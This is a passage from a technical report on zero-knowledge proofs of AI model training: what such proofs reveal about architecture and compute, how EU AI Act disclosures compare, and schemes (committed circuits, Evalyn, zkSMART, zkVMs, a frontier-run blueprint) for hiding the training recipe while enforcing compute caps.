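A rival state could also use the scale of a run to estimate the trainer's computing capacity. If it knew that a run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations over 67 days, it could work out that the trainer had the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s. For a country that had acquired chips despite export controls, revealing this might do more damage than revealing the width of a layer.

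### What regulators can already ask for

A regulator in the European Union could already get most of this information. The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires developers of general-purpose models to document the architecture, the number of parameters, the number of data points and the computing resources used for training. *Article 53* requires them to give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. *Annex XII* also entitles companies that build products on a model to a description of its architecture and number of parameters.

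Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* sets how precise these descriptions must be for each type of recipient. The table applies it to a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, at the lowest precision the form accepts.

| Fact | Auditor with the circuit | AI Office, on request | Company that builds on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
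| Number of weights | 405.8 billion | 4.1 × 10¹¹ | between 100 and 500 billion |
| Layers, widths, heads | all of them, exactly | about 120 words on architecture and design | about 20 words |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 1.6 × 10¹³ | over 10 trillion, from a public summary |
| Training operations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | nothing |
| Origin and cleaning of the data | a fingerprint | several descriptions of 200 to 400 words | types of source, and about 300 words on cleaning |

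The AI Office can get practically everything the proof would reveal about scale, and more than it would reveal about data. Because one form lists the model's size, tokens and operations, the Office can also check the developer's figures against the six-operations rule. The form would reveal less than the proof about architecture, because it has no field for the number of layers or heads, and "a transformer" with a sentence of detail would fill the recommended 20 words.

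The Commission can demand much more if it decides to evaluate a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets it demand source code, weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer therefore has no legal basis for keeping a circuit diagram secret from the Commission, though the Commission must tailor its demands to the purpose of the evaluation.

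The secrecy of all this material depends on legal duties. The AI Act's *Article 78* requires authorities to protect trade secrets, request only what is strictly necessary and delete the data when they no longer need it. It also allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. Under the July regulation, a developer facing a fine may send named outside lawyers and technical experts to read the unredacted file, which can include other companies' documents, as long as they pass nothing on. These safeguards may well work, but they rely on the conduct of everyone with access to the file, whereas the secrecy of data in the witness would not.

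### What the public knows

Rivals have no right to see these documents, and the Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter* only encourages developers to consider publishing them. When a developer releases a model's weights, as with DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, anyone can read its architecture, so a proof would reveal nothing new about its dimensions. Other companies have become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers out of 100, found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. It describes companies as most opaque about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

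The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored no points for information about the model, a category that covers size and architecture. Meta documented Llama 3 thoroughly but released no technical report for its successor, Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

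This silence suggests developers attach some value to these facts, but it doesn't prove they are valuable. A company might withhold the number of weights in a model to protect a competitive lead, to avoid awkward questions about cost, or because it sees no benefit in publishing.

Outsiders already estimate the scale of undisclosed runs, often from hardware. Suppose an analyst learns that a developer ran 16,384 H100s for 67 days. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and large runs use perhaps 30 to 50 per cent of that, so the run took between 2.8 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The true figure for Llama 3.1 405B lies in the middle of this range. The analyst can tell from such an estimate whether a run passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but can't separate the size of the model from the amount of text, or learn anything about layers or heads. Those details are the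 main things a rival would learn from an ordinary proof.

### How much the secrecy is worth

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues disagree with Baker and colleagues about whether the architecture has to leak. The auditor in their proposed design sees only a fingerprint of the training specification. They say an outsider could infer only the number of layers and the approximate scale, both of which developers must already disclose under the regulatory regimes they have in mind.

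They are right about scale, at least where the AI Office is concerned. Their claim about layers is weaker, since neither Annex XI nor the form mentions the number of layers. "Already disclosed" also means disclosed to an authority that asks, whereas a public proof would reveal the information to anyone who downloads it.

Their design may also reveal scale more exactly than they suggest. To enforce a cap on computation, each step's proof carries a public running total of operations. An auditor who has the totals for two consecutive steps can subtract them to find the operations in one step, which for most of the Llama run would be 6 × 405.8 billion × 2²⁴, or about 4.1 × 10¹⁹. The auditor would not know the number of weights or tokens separately, but developers often choose batch sizes that are powers of two. Batches of 2²⁴, 2²⁵ and 2²⁶ tokens would imply 406, 203 and 101 billion weights, and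 the AI Office could pick the right one because it can ask for the model's size to two significant figures. A jump in the difference partway through the run would show that the trainer had doubled the batch.

The leak does a developer little harm when the verifier is a regulator bound by Article 78, and the developer can limit it further by sending the statement only to the regulator. Customers, courts and the public then cannot check the proof themselves. If the proof is publicly checkable, the harm is close to nothing for an open-weight model, moderate for a standard design of undisclosed size, and serious for a new architecture.

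Baker and colleagues' concern matters most in an agreement between states. Scale is hard to keep secret there, because states that cap training compute have to let each other check at least that every run stays below the cap. Baker and colleagues include public disclosure of training compute among the rules that states might adopt. But a cap on operations depends on the product of weights and tokens, so enforcing it doesn't require knowing the number of layers or the layout of the attention heads. An ordinary proof would still reveal those details to the other side, and no court could stop a state from using them to improve its own models.

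## Can the architecture be committed to instead of disclosed?

The auditor learns the architecture because the circuit is part of the statement. A trainer could instead keep the circuit secret, publish only a commitment to it, and prove that the hidden weights satisfy the committed circuit. Allen and colleagues list this property, architecture privacy, alongside input and weight privacy. They note that most deployments reveal the architecture and that hiding it reduces efficiency.

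### Writing the circuit as matrices

To commit to a circuit, the trainer has to write it as data, usually as a rank-1 constraint system (R1CS). The trainer puts every value in the computation into one list z, and each constraint requires the product of two weighted sums of entries of z to equal a third weighted sum.

*zkVC* (2025), which speeds up proofs for transformers, uses the example y = (x₁ + w)(x₂ + w). If x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 and the secret w = 4, then y = 42 and z = (1, 2, 3, 4, 42), where the leading 1 is there for constants. One constraint is enough:

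- row of A: (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), which picks out x₁ + w = 6
- row of B: (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), which picks out x₂ + w = 7
- row of C: (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which picks out y = 42

A larger circuit has more rows, and the whole condition is

(Az) ∘ (Bz) = Cz

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrices A, B and C are the circuit, and z holds the data that flow through it. The trainer can therefore commit to all three matrices and prove that some secret z satisfies the equation.

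This takes a lot of storage for neural networks because every multiplication of two variables needs its own constraint. Suppose a network with 2³⁰ weights (about 1.07 billion) processes one token, which takes 2³⁰ constraints, one per weight. Each constraint has at least one non-zero entry in each of the three matrices, and the trainer has to record that entry's row, column and value. At 32 bytes per number, the description of the circuit takes up at least 309 GB before proving starts.

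A well-known shortcut for checking a matrix product Y = XW is to pick a random vector r and test whether X(Wr) = Yr. A wrong Y passes this test with negligible probability. For an a × n matrix times an n × b matrix, the ordinary method needs abn constraints. Wang reduces this to the order of an + nb in ZK-DeepSeek. When all dimensions are 1,024, that is a few million constraints instead of a billion.

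The shortcut is hard to combine with a committed circuit, however. The most efficient way to use r is to write it into the constraints as coefficients, but r has to be new for every proof, and the trainer has already fixed the coefficients by committing to them.

### Is the hidden circuit legitimate?

*Efficient Functional Commitments* (Boneh, Nguyen and Ozdemir, 2021) develops committed circuits for secret decision rules, such as credit scores and bail decisions. The operator commits to a function f once and later proves y = f(x) for each person, so everyone can be sure the same rule applied to them.

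A verifying key already summarizes a circuit in a few hundred bytes, so it might seem to be a ready-made commitment. Daza, Montes and Ràfols, in *Improving the Efficiency of Function-Hiding Functional Commitments*, give three reasons why it isn't enough:

1. Proof systems assume that someone trustworthy derived the key. Here the trainer derives it, and nobody else can check it against the circuit.
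2. An ordinary zero-knowledge proof may leak information about the circuit.
3. The hidden constraints may not define a function at all.

The second problem includes guessing an architecture and comparing keys, so a commitment to the circuit needs the same random masking that Liang and colleagues apply to each row of weights. Daza and colleagues add randomness when they encode the circuit. Their proofs are about 1.6 kB long, compared with about 21 kB for those of Boneh and colleagues.

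The third problem is that hidden constraints may allow more than one output for the same input. If the constraint is y · y = x and x is 4, y can be 2 or −2, so a trainer who hid the constraint could choose the answer. Boneh and colleagues rule this out with a proof of function relation, which shows that the committed constraints allow exactly one output for each input. It is enough for each constraint to compute one new value from earlier ones. In matrix terms, A and B have non-zero entries only below the diagonal, and C has them only on the diagonal. The trainer can prove this without revealing the entries.

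This condition is hard for neural networks to meet. To round a number, a circuit usually lets the trainer supply the quotient and remainder and then checks them. This violates the condition because no constraint computes the remainder from earlier values. Computing a 16-bit ReLU with only multiplication and addition can take about 500 multiplications, compared with fewer than 20 using the usual method. A scheme for neural networks therefore needs a more flexible test.

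Being a function is also a weak requirement. A circuit that ignores the weights and always outputs a loss of 2.1 is a function, and an auditor who can't see the circuit can't reject it. This matters less for credit scores, where the aim is to apply the same rule to everyone, but it means the proof can't support a claim about a model's quality.

One remedy is to reveal part of the circuit. Namboothiry's *Revealable Functional Commitments* lets the operator publish a chosen set of constraints, prove that they belong to the hidden circuit, and prove that certain values are locked, meaning that no constraint outside the published set uses them. For example, the owner of an image classifier could reveal the loss formula and lock the correct labels, so that the hidden part would have to produce its predictions without using them.

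Language models make this harder because the correct answer at one position is the input at the next, so the trainer can't lock away the answers without also hiding the text from the model. A hidden circuit could copy the next token from its input and reach a loss close to zero. An auditor could prevent this by supplying only the beginning of a text and revealing each next token after the trainer has committed to a prediction, but that takes a separate round for every predicted token.

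### What the definitions cover

In the ordinary definition of zero knowledge, the simulator receives the circuit R and the public input x. Boneh and colleagues use a stronger property called index privacy, in which the simulator doesn't receive the circuit. As Namboothiry states it, there must be an efficient simulator S such that

S(x, 1^|R|) ≈ the auditor's view of a proof by a trainer who holds R, x and w.

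The term 1^|R| is a string of |R| ones, the conventional way to pass a size to an algorithm. So the definition hides how the circuit's parts connect but lets the auditor learn the circuit's size. Daza and colleagues write the simulator's input as just x, but restrict the functions to circuits of bounded size.

The trainer in the earlier example wants to keep secret whether a model has 24 layers of width 2,048 or 48 layers of width 1,024. By the parameter formula, the first has about 1.21 billion weights in its layers and the second 0.60 billion. In plain R1CS with one constraint per multiplication, the circuits would round up to 2³¹ and 2³⁰ constraints, so an auditor could still tell them apart even under a scheme with perfect index privacy. To prevent this, the trainer would have to pad the smaller circuit to the size of the larger one. Two models with the same total size but different layouts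 would already be indistinguishable.

A trainer who reuses one commitment for several models also reveals that the models share an architecture. Using a fresh random string for each commitment would prevent this.

### Constraints with parameters

To make R1CS more efficient for convolutional networks, Guo and colleagues generalize it to a parametrized version, pR1CS, which makes it easier to commit to an architecture. For example, suppose the trainer uses the random vector r to prove that XW = Y, where the matrices are 1,024 × 1,024. If r is part of the data in z, then Wr, X(Wr) and Yr each take about a million constraints. If the committed matrices instead contain a placeholder that the auditor later fills with r, Wr and Yr become plain weighted sums. Only X(Wr) still needs about a million constraints, so the proof needs a third as many as before. Guo and colleagues report that proving a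 matrix product is at least three times as fast in pR1CS as in ordinary R1CS, although proving time depends on more than the number of constraints.

The second component is a proof of functional relation, which shows that the committed architecture is valid. The auditor then checks a prediction on a public input without learning its layout.

In a test on VGG-16, the scheme proved 64 predictions together. It took 30 per cent longer than the fastest scheme it was compared with, which was published in 2023 and reveals the architecture, and was 2.3 times as fast as *zkCNN*.

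The 30 per cent figure probably understates how much hiding a layout slows proving today. VerfCNN, a later system that keeps only the weights secret, is 6.7 times as fast as *zkCNN* on the same network. If the two speed-ups are comparable, proving with a hidden architecture takes about three times as long as the best proof with a public one. The comparison is rough, because proving 64 predictions together shares some work that a single proof has to do in full.

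Committing to constraint matrices doesn't by itself hide their dimensions. An auditor could still get an upper bound on the amount of computation in VGG-16 and would know that the proof covered 64 inputs. But the bound wouldn't show how the computation is divided between layers.

### Hiding the graph behind a second proof

Evalyn, the system in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025), represents the network as a graph whose nodes are operations on whole matrices, such as products, sums or activations, rather than single multiplications.

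Take one layer without its activation, Y = WX + B, where W has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), X = (3, 1) and B = (1, 0). The output is (6, 1). The proof works from the output back to the inputs:

1. The auditor picks random numbers, say u = (2, 3), and the trainer claims that u · Y = 15.
2. At the sum, the claim splits into u · (WX) = 13 and u · B = 2.
3. At the product, the trainer combines the rows of W using u, which gives (2, 7), and claims that (2, 7) · (3, 1) = 13. A protocol similar to sumcheck reduces this to one claim about W and one about X.
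4. The auditor checks the claims about W and B against the commitments to the weights. The claim about X becomes the starting point for the layer below.

Each step reuses the random numbers from the step before, so the trainer doesn't have to commit to the intermediate matrices (Cong 2025, *zkSNARKs for matrix computations*).

An auditor who saw these messages could reconstruct the graph, just as in the toy transformer. In Evalyn the trainer keeps them secret and sends a second proof, which shows that the trainer holds messages that would pass every check. Cong and colleagues call this a proof of proof. The idea predates Evalyn. Nomos, a blockchain project, credits it to an earlier system called Zexe and describes it for a public list of functions. An ordinary proof has to identify the function it concerns, but with one layer of recursion the trainer can prove that a valid proof exists for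 some function on the list without identifying which.

To test Evalyn, Cong and colleagues used a chain of 1,024 identical layers, each computing sigmoid(WX + B) on a list of 1,024 numbers. The network has about 1.07 billion weights, stored as 8-bit numbers. On a server with 64 processor threads, the results were:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Running the network without a proof | 3.53 seconds |
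| Committing to the weights | 1,277 seconds |
| Committing to the structure | 747 seconds |
| Proving one run | 2,091 seconds |
| Checking the proof | 0.17 seconds |
| Length of the proof | 98.84 kB |
| Peak memory | 87 GB |

Proving takes about 590 times as long as running the network. Slightly more than half of that time, 1,113 seconds, is spent on the proof of proof and on proving that the trainer derived the random numbers correctly by hashing. Together, those two stages both shorten the proof and hide the graph. They should get faster, because they use a Groth16 prover that Cong and colleagues had not yet parallelized.

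Groth16 needs a separate setup for each circuit, so using it to prove that another proof is valid could leak the architecture again if the checking circuit's shape follows the network's graph. A checking circuit with a fixed shape that reads the graph as secret data would avoid this.

Proof length reveals a little about the architecture. For Evalyn, it grows with the logarithm of Mn, where M is the number of matrix operations and n is the width. The proof for the 16-layer version of the test network is about 87 kB, and each doubling of depth adds roughly 2 kB. If length depended only on the product Mn, an auditor could not use it to distinguish 1,024 layers of width 1,024 from 64 layers of width 16,384, which have 16 times as many weights. The trainer's 24 layers of width 2,048 would also have a proof of the same length as 48 layers of width 1,024, but would take twice as long to prove, since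 proving time grows with Mn².

The test is better evidence of speed than of the ability to hide complicated designs, because its network is a simple chain of identical layers with no skip connections, attention or mixture of experts. Cong's thesis extends the same methods to attention layers.

Memory limits the size of model the system can handle. Memory use grows roughly with the number of weights, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need more than 30 TB. Cong and colleagues suggest splitting a large model into pieces and committing to the values between them, which lowers peak memory but makes the proof longer and gives the auditor more work. An auditor might then be able to count the pieces. To prevent this, the trainer would need to split every model into the same number of pieces or merge the proofs.

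### Sparse matrices for large networks

In *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*, Cong, Chow and colleagues (2026) return to constraint matrices but make them much smaller. In their system, zkSMART, each entry of the list z is a matrix, and each constraint is an equation between matrices. They call this format high-dimensional R1CS.

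For example, take two layers without activations, Y₁ = W₁X and Y₂ = W₂(Y₁ + X), where adding X is a skip connection. The list is z = (X, W₁, W₂, Y₁, Y₂), and the structure is:

| Constraint | Left factor | Right factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | W₁ | X | Y₁ |
| Second layer | W₂ | Y₁ + X | Y₂ |

This takes seven non-zero entries whether the layers have width 2 or 16,384. The skip connection is a single entry in a committed matrix. Plain R1CS would need about two million constraints for the same two layers at width 1,024, even if X were a single list of numbers.

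The small structure also improves security. A trainer who hides an ordinary R1CS circuit with billions of coefficients could hide a second set of weights among them and ignore the weights in the public commitment. A structure with a few thousand entries is too small to hold a second set. The auditor would still need to know that every weight matrix in z comes from the published commitment.

For M matrices of size n × n, zkSMART's proving time and memory grow with n²M, and its proof length and checking time grow with log(nM). Cong and colleagues say this lets it handle networks with up to a billion weights, about the size of the network in Evalyn's test. They also report that zkSMART proves deep networks faster than Evalyn does.

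That is a reversal, since Cong's thesis introduced Evalyn to avoid zkSMART's overhead from committing to intermediate matrices. Evalyn's timings suggest an explanation. In its test, the intermediate values are lists of 1,024 numbers, which are quick to commit to, while the proof of proof has to cover the checks for every layer. In a deep network with small inputs, proving those checks can easily take longer than committing to the intermediate values.

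| System | What the trainer hides | Demonstration | What the auditor can still infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| pR1CS, by Guo and colleagues | layer order, kernel sizes, strides, skip connections | VGG-16, 64 inputs at once | a bound on total size, the number of inputs |
| Evalyn | the graph of matrix operations | 1,024 layers, 1.07 billion weights, one input | a rough value of Mn from the proof's length |
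| zkSMART | the same graph, as sparse matrices | intended for up to a billion weights | a rough value of nM from the proof's length |

None of the three hides scale completely, but all hide the kind of detail whose disclosure would harm a developer with a new design, such as which operations feed into which.

### Backward passes and optimizer steps

These systems are designed to prove what a finished network computes. A proof of training also has to cover the backward pass and the weight update, and the matrix formats can express both. For each forward product Y = WX, the backward pass adds two more:

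G_W = G_Y Xᵀ and G_X = Wᵀ G_Y

where G_Y is the gradient with respect to Y, and so on. The number of products therefore roughly triples. The transposes are free, because uᵀWv and vᵀWᵀu are the same number.

The graph is no longer a simple chain, because both Y and G_W depend on X. The proof produces one claim about X from Y and another from G_W, and the trainer has to merge the two claims or commit to X. Batching makes X large, so the comparison between Evalyn and zkSMART could change again.

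Batching would probably lower the overhead of the matrix products, because the whole batch shares one set of weights. Ordinary computation grows in proportion to the batch size, while the proof's work on the weights stays the same. The proof's work on activations and rounding does grow with the batch. The optimizer adds more non-linear work, since Adam takes a square root and a division for every weight at every step, whereas Evalyn's test has one activation for every 1,024 weights.

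Attention causes a different problem because each sequence needs its own matrix products. For most of the Llama 3.1 405B run, a batch held 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens. Two products per head, with 128 heads and 126 layers, make 32,256 products per sequence. The backward pass triples that, for a total of about 200 million per batch, so the structure would no longer be small. The trainer could shrink it by proving one sequence's graph and repeating it, but the number of repetitions equals the batch size, and the circuit's shape would reveal it unless the trainer hid it too.

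Legitimacy is the harder problem. Suppose a trainer has stolen weights w_s and hides a circuit that computes the "gradient" as g = (w − w_s)/a, where a is the learning rate. The update then gives

w′ = w − a · g = w_s

so a single step turns any starting weights into the stolen ones. The trainer could supply w_s as part of the "training data", which is secret anyway. This circuit is a function, so it passes a proof of function relation. With a public circuit, the auditor would notice at once.

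To rule this out, the trainer would have to prove that the hidden backward pass is the derivative of the hidden forward pass, and that the update follows an agreed rule. This looks feasible in a format like zkSMART's. The proof would check that each forward product in the committed structure has its two matching backward products, and the check would run over a list of matrix operations instead of billions of single multiplications. Alternatively, the trainer could commit only to the forward graph and prove that a public program derived the rest from it. A zkVM would suit this, and the trainer would need to do it only once for each structure. Both methods would reveal the update rule, because the auditor has to agree to it, but the layers, their connections and the choice of which layers to freeze could stay secret.

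The committed structure can stay the same from one step to the next, so a one-time computation like Evalyn's 747 seconds would be negligible over a run of a million steps. If the batch size or sequence length changes during a run, the trainer needs a new structure each time, and publishing each one would reveal how many times the recipe changed. As in Zexe, the trainer could instead commit to a list of structures and prove recursively that each step used one of them. The auditor would then learn at most the length of the list.

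## Does a general-purpose proof machine keep the training recipe private?

An ordinary proof of training reveals the recipe because the proof's circuit encodes it. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, uses a circuit that describes a processor instead of a model, and the trainer proves that the processor ran a certain program correctly. The circuit is the same whether the program sorts a list of names or checks a training step, so it doesn't encode the recipe.

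To make a proof, the machine runs the program one instruction at a time and records its state after each instruction in a table called the execution trace. For a program that computes 3 × 4 + 5, the trace could look like this:

| Row | Instruction | Register A | Register B | Register C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | put 3 in A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | put 4 in B | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | put A × B in C | 3 | 4 | 12 |
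| 4 | add 5 to C | 3 | 4 | 17 |

The trainer proves that each row of the table follows from the previous one by the processor's rules, without showing the auditor the table. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) tests six of these machines, all of which run programs for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Long calculations need a huge number of rows, so proof machines also have built-in circuits for frequent operations such as hashing, each with its own table (*Unaligned Incentives*, 2025).

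The auditor still needs to know which program ran, and gets a short key that identifies it. If the trainer wrote a new program for each model, the program would reveal the architecture just as a circuit does. The trainer can avoid this by using a single program that handles every model and reads the architecture as secret data. Its main loop takes the next operation from a hidden list and checks it. The auditor can read the whole program without learning the list's length or contents.

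### Cycles, segments and built-in circuits

A loop over 126 layers takes longer than a loop over 24, and an unprotected proof reveals the difference. RISC Zero's zkVM measures programs in clock cycles, usually one per instruction, and the number of cycles directly affects proof size and proving time. The zkVM splits long programs into segments of 2²⁰ cycles, about a million, and proves each one separately. Suppose the checking program takes 2 million cycles to start and 5 million per layer, and the trainer sends 117 segment proofs. The program ran for between 121.6 and 122.7 million cycles, so the model has 24 layers.

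The same problem affects older designs. *Cheesecloth* (2023) describes a system for proving that software has a security flaw without showing how to exploit it. Its statement includes an upper limit on how long the program ran. The earlier systems Pantry and Buffet disclose a limit for every loop, and vRAM discloses every instruction that the program executed. Disclosing a limit for every loop would harm a trainer's privacy, because a training program loops over layers, tokens and widths.

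Some machines also reveal the mix of operations a program uses. SP1, a zkVM from the company Succinct, splits programs into shards. In the release *sp1-stark 5.2.4*, each shard's proof contains the size of every table that the shard uses. If such a machine had a built-in circuit for multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a sum, checking 4,605 entries of one matrix product would use it 75 million times for a model of width 16,384 and 38 million times for a width of 8,192. The choice of circuits can also reveal the optimizer. If the proof of a weight update never used a square-root circuit, the optimizer almost certainly wasn't Adam.

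Recursion removes these clues. According to RISC Zero's *Proof System Overview*, the machine merges a list of segment proofs into a single proof and can then compress that into a Groth16 proof. RISC Zero's *Cryptographic Security Model* warns that proofs leak the length of the execution before recursion, but states that recursive proofs leak nothing about that length. SP1 needs an extra step because its shards can have different sets of tables. According to Succinct's *Recursion*, it first converts each shard's proof to a uniform shape and then merges the results.

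Recursion hides the length of a program, but the final proof may still not be zero-knowledge. The investment firm a16z, which develops a zkVM called Jolt, explains in *Putting the zk in zkVM* that most zkVMs are not zero-knowledge unless the trainer wraps the result in a further proof. In SP1, only the final Groth16 or Plonk wrapper is zero-knowledge, according to Succinct's *Security Model*. RISC Zero aims for perfect zero knowledge but has not written a mathematical proof that it achieves this, and it urges caution where privacy is critical. In July 2024, after new research on systems of this type, it warned users that it could not provably claim zero knowledge, though it knew of no attack. Jolt now hides its sumcheck messages behind commitments and proves that the hidden messages would pass the auditor's checks, which adds only about 3 kB.

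The auditor also has to trust more complicated software. The security firm OtterSec found six systems, including Jolt, that could accept proofs of false statements (*Unfaithful Claims*, 2026). These systems sometimes left the public claim out of the hash that produces the auditor's random numbers, so a cheating trainer could see the numbers first and then choose a claim to fit them.

### A blueprint for frontier runs

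Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to use a zkVM for the largest training runs. Their design is still a blueprint, and they estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. The design covers the main training phase of dense models, which use all their weights on every token.

Running the training inside the zkVM would be far too slow. Instead, the trainer's GPUs do the calculation as usual and a public program in the zkVM checks selected results:

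1. Before training, the trainer writes a specification of one complete training step. It lists each layer's forward and backward operations, the optimizer, the batch size, the random seeds, the number formats and how the machines divide the work. The trainer publishes a hash that covers this specification, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. The auditor picks random records from the dataset. The trainer runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. This opening proof connects the hash to real hardware.
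3. At every step, the GPUs hash six tensors (tables of numbers) per layer: its input and output, the queries, keys and values of its attention part, and the attention part's output. The trainer publishes the hashes in a chain.
4. Devices on the cables between machines hash the messages that pass through. Without these devices, a trainer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.
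5. The auditor signs the end of the chain, which freezes it, and only then reveals which steps, layers and entries to check. The trainer recomputes those steps from stored weights and proves that the chosen entries are correct.
6. Each step proof also adds the step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still below a limit declared at the start.

Suppose the auditor picks one entry of a layer's output. The trainer secretly gives the program a row of the input, (3, 1), a column of the weights, (2, −4), and the output entry, 2. The program checks that these numbers match the published hashes and that 3 · 2 + 1 · (−4) = 2. It looks up the activation, which for ReLU is also 2, and checks that the message to the next machine contains a 2 at the position the specification requires.

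Sampling is necessary because the program checks the GPUs' actual arithmetic, including rounding, while most other systems prove a whole-number version of the training. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of additions. If a computer keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The random-vector shortcut for checking a matrix product adds numbers in a different order from the GPU, so it would reject correct results. Because of rounding, the trainer also has to configure the GPUs to produce exactly the same bits when they repeat a step.

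### How much the design gives away

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the length of the hash chain to reveal the number of layers, and the trainer's storage or regulatory filings to reveal the approximate scale, but nothing more. In the paper's formal appendix, however, the auditor also sees the number of training steps, public settings that include "the training schedule", the sampled positions, the proof sizes and the hashes from the network devices. The schedule could mean the learning rate, the batch size or both, although the main text puts the batch size and the optimizer in the secret specification.

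The "approximate scale" can also be quite precise. The trainer keeps the weights from recent steps to answer challenges. In the paper's calculation, 100 steps take up 81 TB for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Dividing that by 100 steps and 2 bytes per weight gives 405 billion weights.

Sampling entries reveals the shapes of the tensors, because the auditor has to know how many rows and columns there are to choose entries at random. An auditor who didn't know the width could find it by binary search, first asking for column 32,768 and then for column 49,152 or 16,384, depending on whether the trainer could answer. This would determine any width up to 65,536 in 16 requests. The opening proof similarly reveals the number of records in the dataset, because the auditor needs that number to pick records at random.

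Someone who combines these facts can work out most of the architecture. For Llama 3.1 405B, the sampled positions would show a width of 16,384 for the layer outputs and 1,024 for the keys, so every 16 heads share one set of keys. The public running total and a guess at the batch size give the total number of weights. After a rough allowance for the vocabulary tables, that leaves about 3.19 billion weights per layer, of which the attention matrices account for 0.57 billion. If the remaining 2.62 billion belong to three feed-forward matrices of 16,384 × f, then f is about 53,000, close to Meta's published figure of 53,248. The number of heads, the activation function and the details of the optimizer would remain secret.

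The volume of network traffic also depends on the model's dimensions. When one machine passes a layer's output to another, the message has one row per token and one column per unit of width. For 2,048 tokens, a width of 16,384 and 2 bytes per number, that is 67 MB. In another common arrangement, each machine holds a slice of the weights and collects the rest when it needs them. One layer of Llama 3.1 405B has 3.19 billion weights, so at 2 bytes each, its slices add up to about 6.4 GB.

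The hashes from the network devices have a fixed length, so they don't reveal traffic volumes. But the authors rely on these volumes to catch cheating. They argue that a secretly deeper model would produce more traffic than the declared one, and that extra training steps would show up in a count of the messages. These checks require someone to know how much traffic to expect, and the auditor can't calculate it because they don't have the specification.

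The trainer publishes the hash chain as training proceeds, so the chain also reveals the pace of the run. At the hardware speed Meta reports, most steps in the Llama run would take about 6 seconds. An auditor who can count the GPUs can roughly estimate the operations per step from this timing.

Finally, an auditor could test guesses at the specification against its hash, as with verifying keys. The specification contains the trainer's random seeds, which prevent this if they are long and unpredictable but do little if they are easy to guess, such as 42.

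### Repairs and their price

Most of these clues have a simple repair, although some repairs take something away from the auditor.

| Clue | Repair | What the auditor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| separate hashes for each layer | publish one hash per step, as in the formal appendix | nothing, since the program can open any layer from it |
| sampled entries and records | the auditor sends a random seed, and the program turns it into positions | the freedom to inspect a particular tensor |
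| guessable hash of the specification | add a long random string to the specification | nothing |
| time taken to answer a challenge | answer after an agreed delay | fast answers |
| time between steps | publish the hashes in hourly batches | the chance to question a step within the hour |
| running total of operations | keep it secret and prove it is below the limit | comparison with outside figures |
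| number and volume of messages | the devices publish commitments, and the program compares them with the specification | a direct view of the traffic figures |

The program uses the random seed to generate a number, divides it by the secret width and takes the remainder as the column. The number 1,010,003 gives column 10,579 for a width of 16,384, and column 2,387 for a width of 8,192. The auditor sees only the seed. The program has to take the width from the committed specification and check that the tensor has that shape. Otherwise a trainer could declare half the width and keep half of every tensor out of the sample. The extra work is negligible compared with checking the entries.

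### A secret running total

The trainer can hide the running total the same way as a step counter. Each proof would contain a randomly masked commitment to the total instead of the total itself, and the program would secretly update the total and check it against the limit.

A range proof shows that a secret number is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 100 and the secret total is 85. The trainer shows that the difference, 15, can be written with seven binary digits, which is possible only for numbers from 0 to 127. If the total were 120, the difference would be −20. In arithmetic modulo the prime 10,007, that becomes 9,987, which doesn't fit into seven binary digits, so the trainer can't complete the proof. A limit of 10²⁵ operations needs 84 binary digits. In a zkVM, the program compares the two numbers, and the processor's circuit does the equivalent work.

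*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* provides a precedent for secret counters. It describes commitments that anyone can add together, so an auditor can combine a trainer's commitments to several counts into a commitment to the total. The trainer then discloses only that total, and only where someone needs it, as with export-controlled data.

The auditor loses three things when the total becomes secret. First, the auditor can no longer compare the total with other evidence, such as an estimate from the number of GPUs and the length of the run. The trainer can restore part of this by proving that the total lies in a narrow range. For example, a developer that has told the AI Office its run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations could prove that the total is between 3.75 and 3.85 × 10²⁵. This would confirm that the filing agrees with the declared training without revealing anything beyond what the filing contains.

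The second is a check on the steps without proofs. If the total is public, an auditor who has proofs for steps 1,000 and 5,000 can see whether the total grew by 4,000 times the operations of one step. If the total is secret, the program has to make that comparison. More simply, the trainer could calculate the total for the whole run inside one proof and show that it is below the limit, because the operations in a step depend only on the specification and the step's number.

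The third loss is detail, which the trainer controls by choosing the limit. A limit of 3.9 × 10²⁵ for a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ would reveal almost as much as the total itself. If every developer used the same limits, such as 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, the auditor would learn only which band the run falls into, which is enough to apply a legal threshold but not to judge how far above it a model is.

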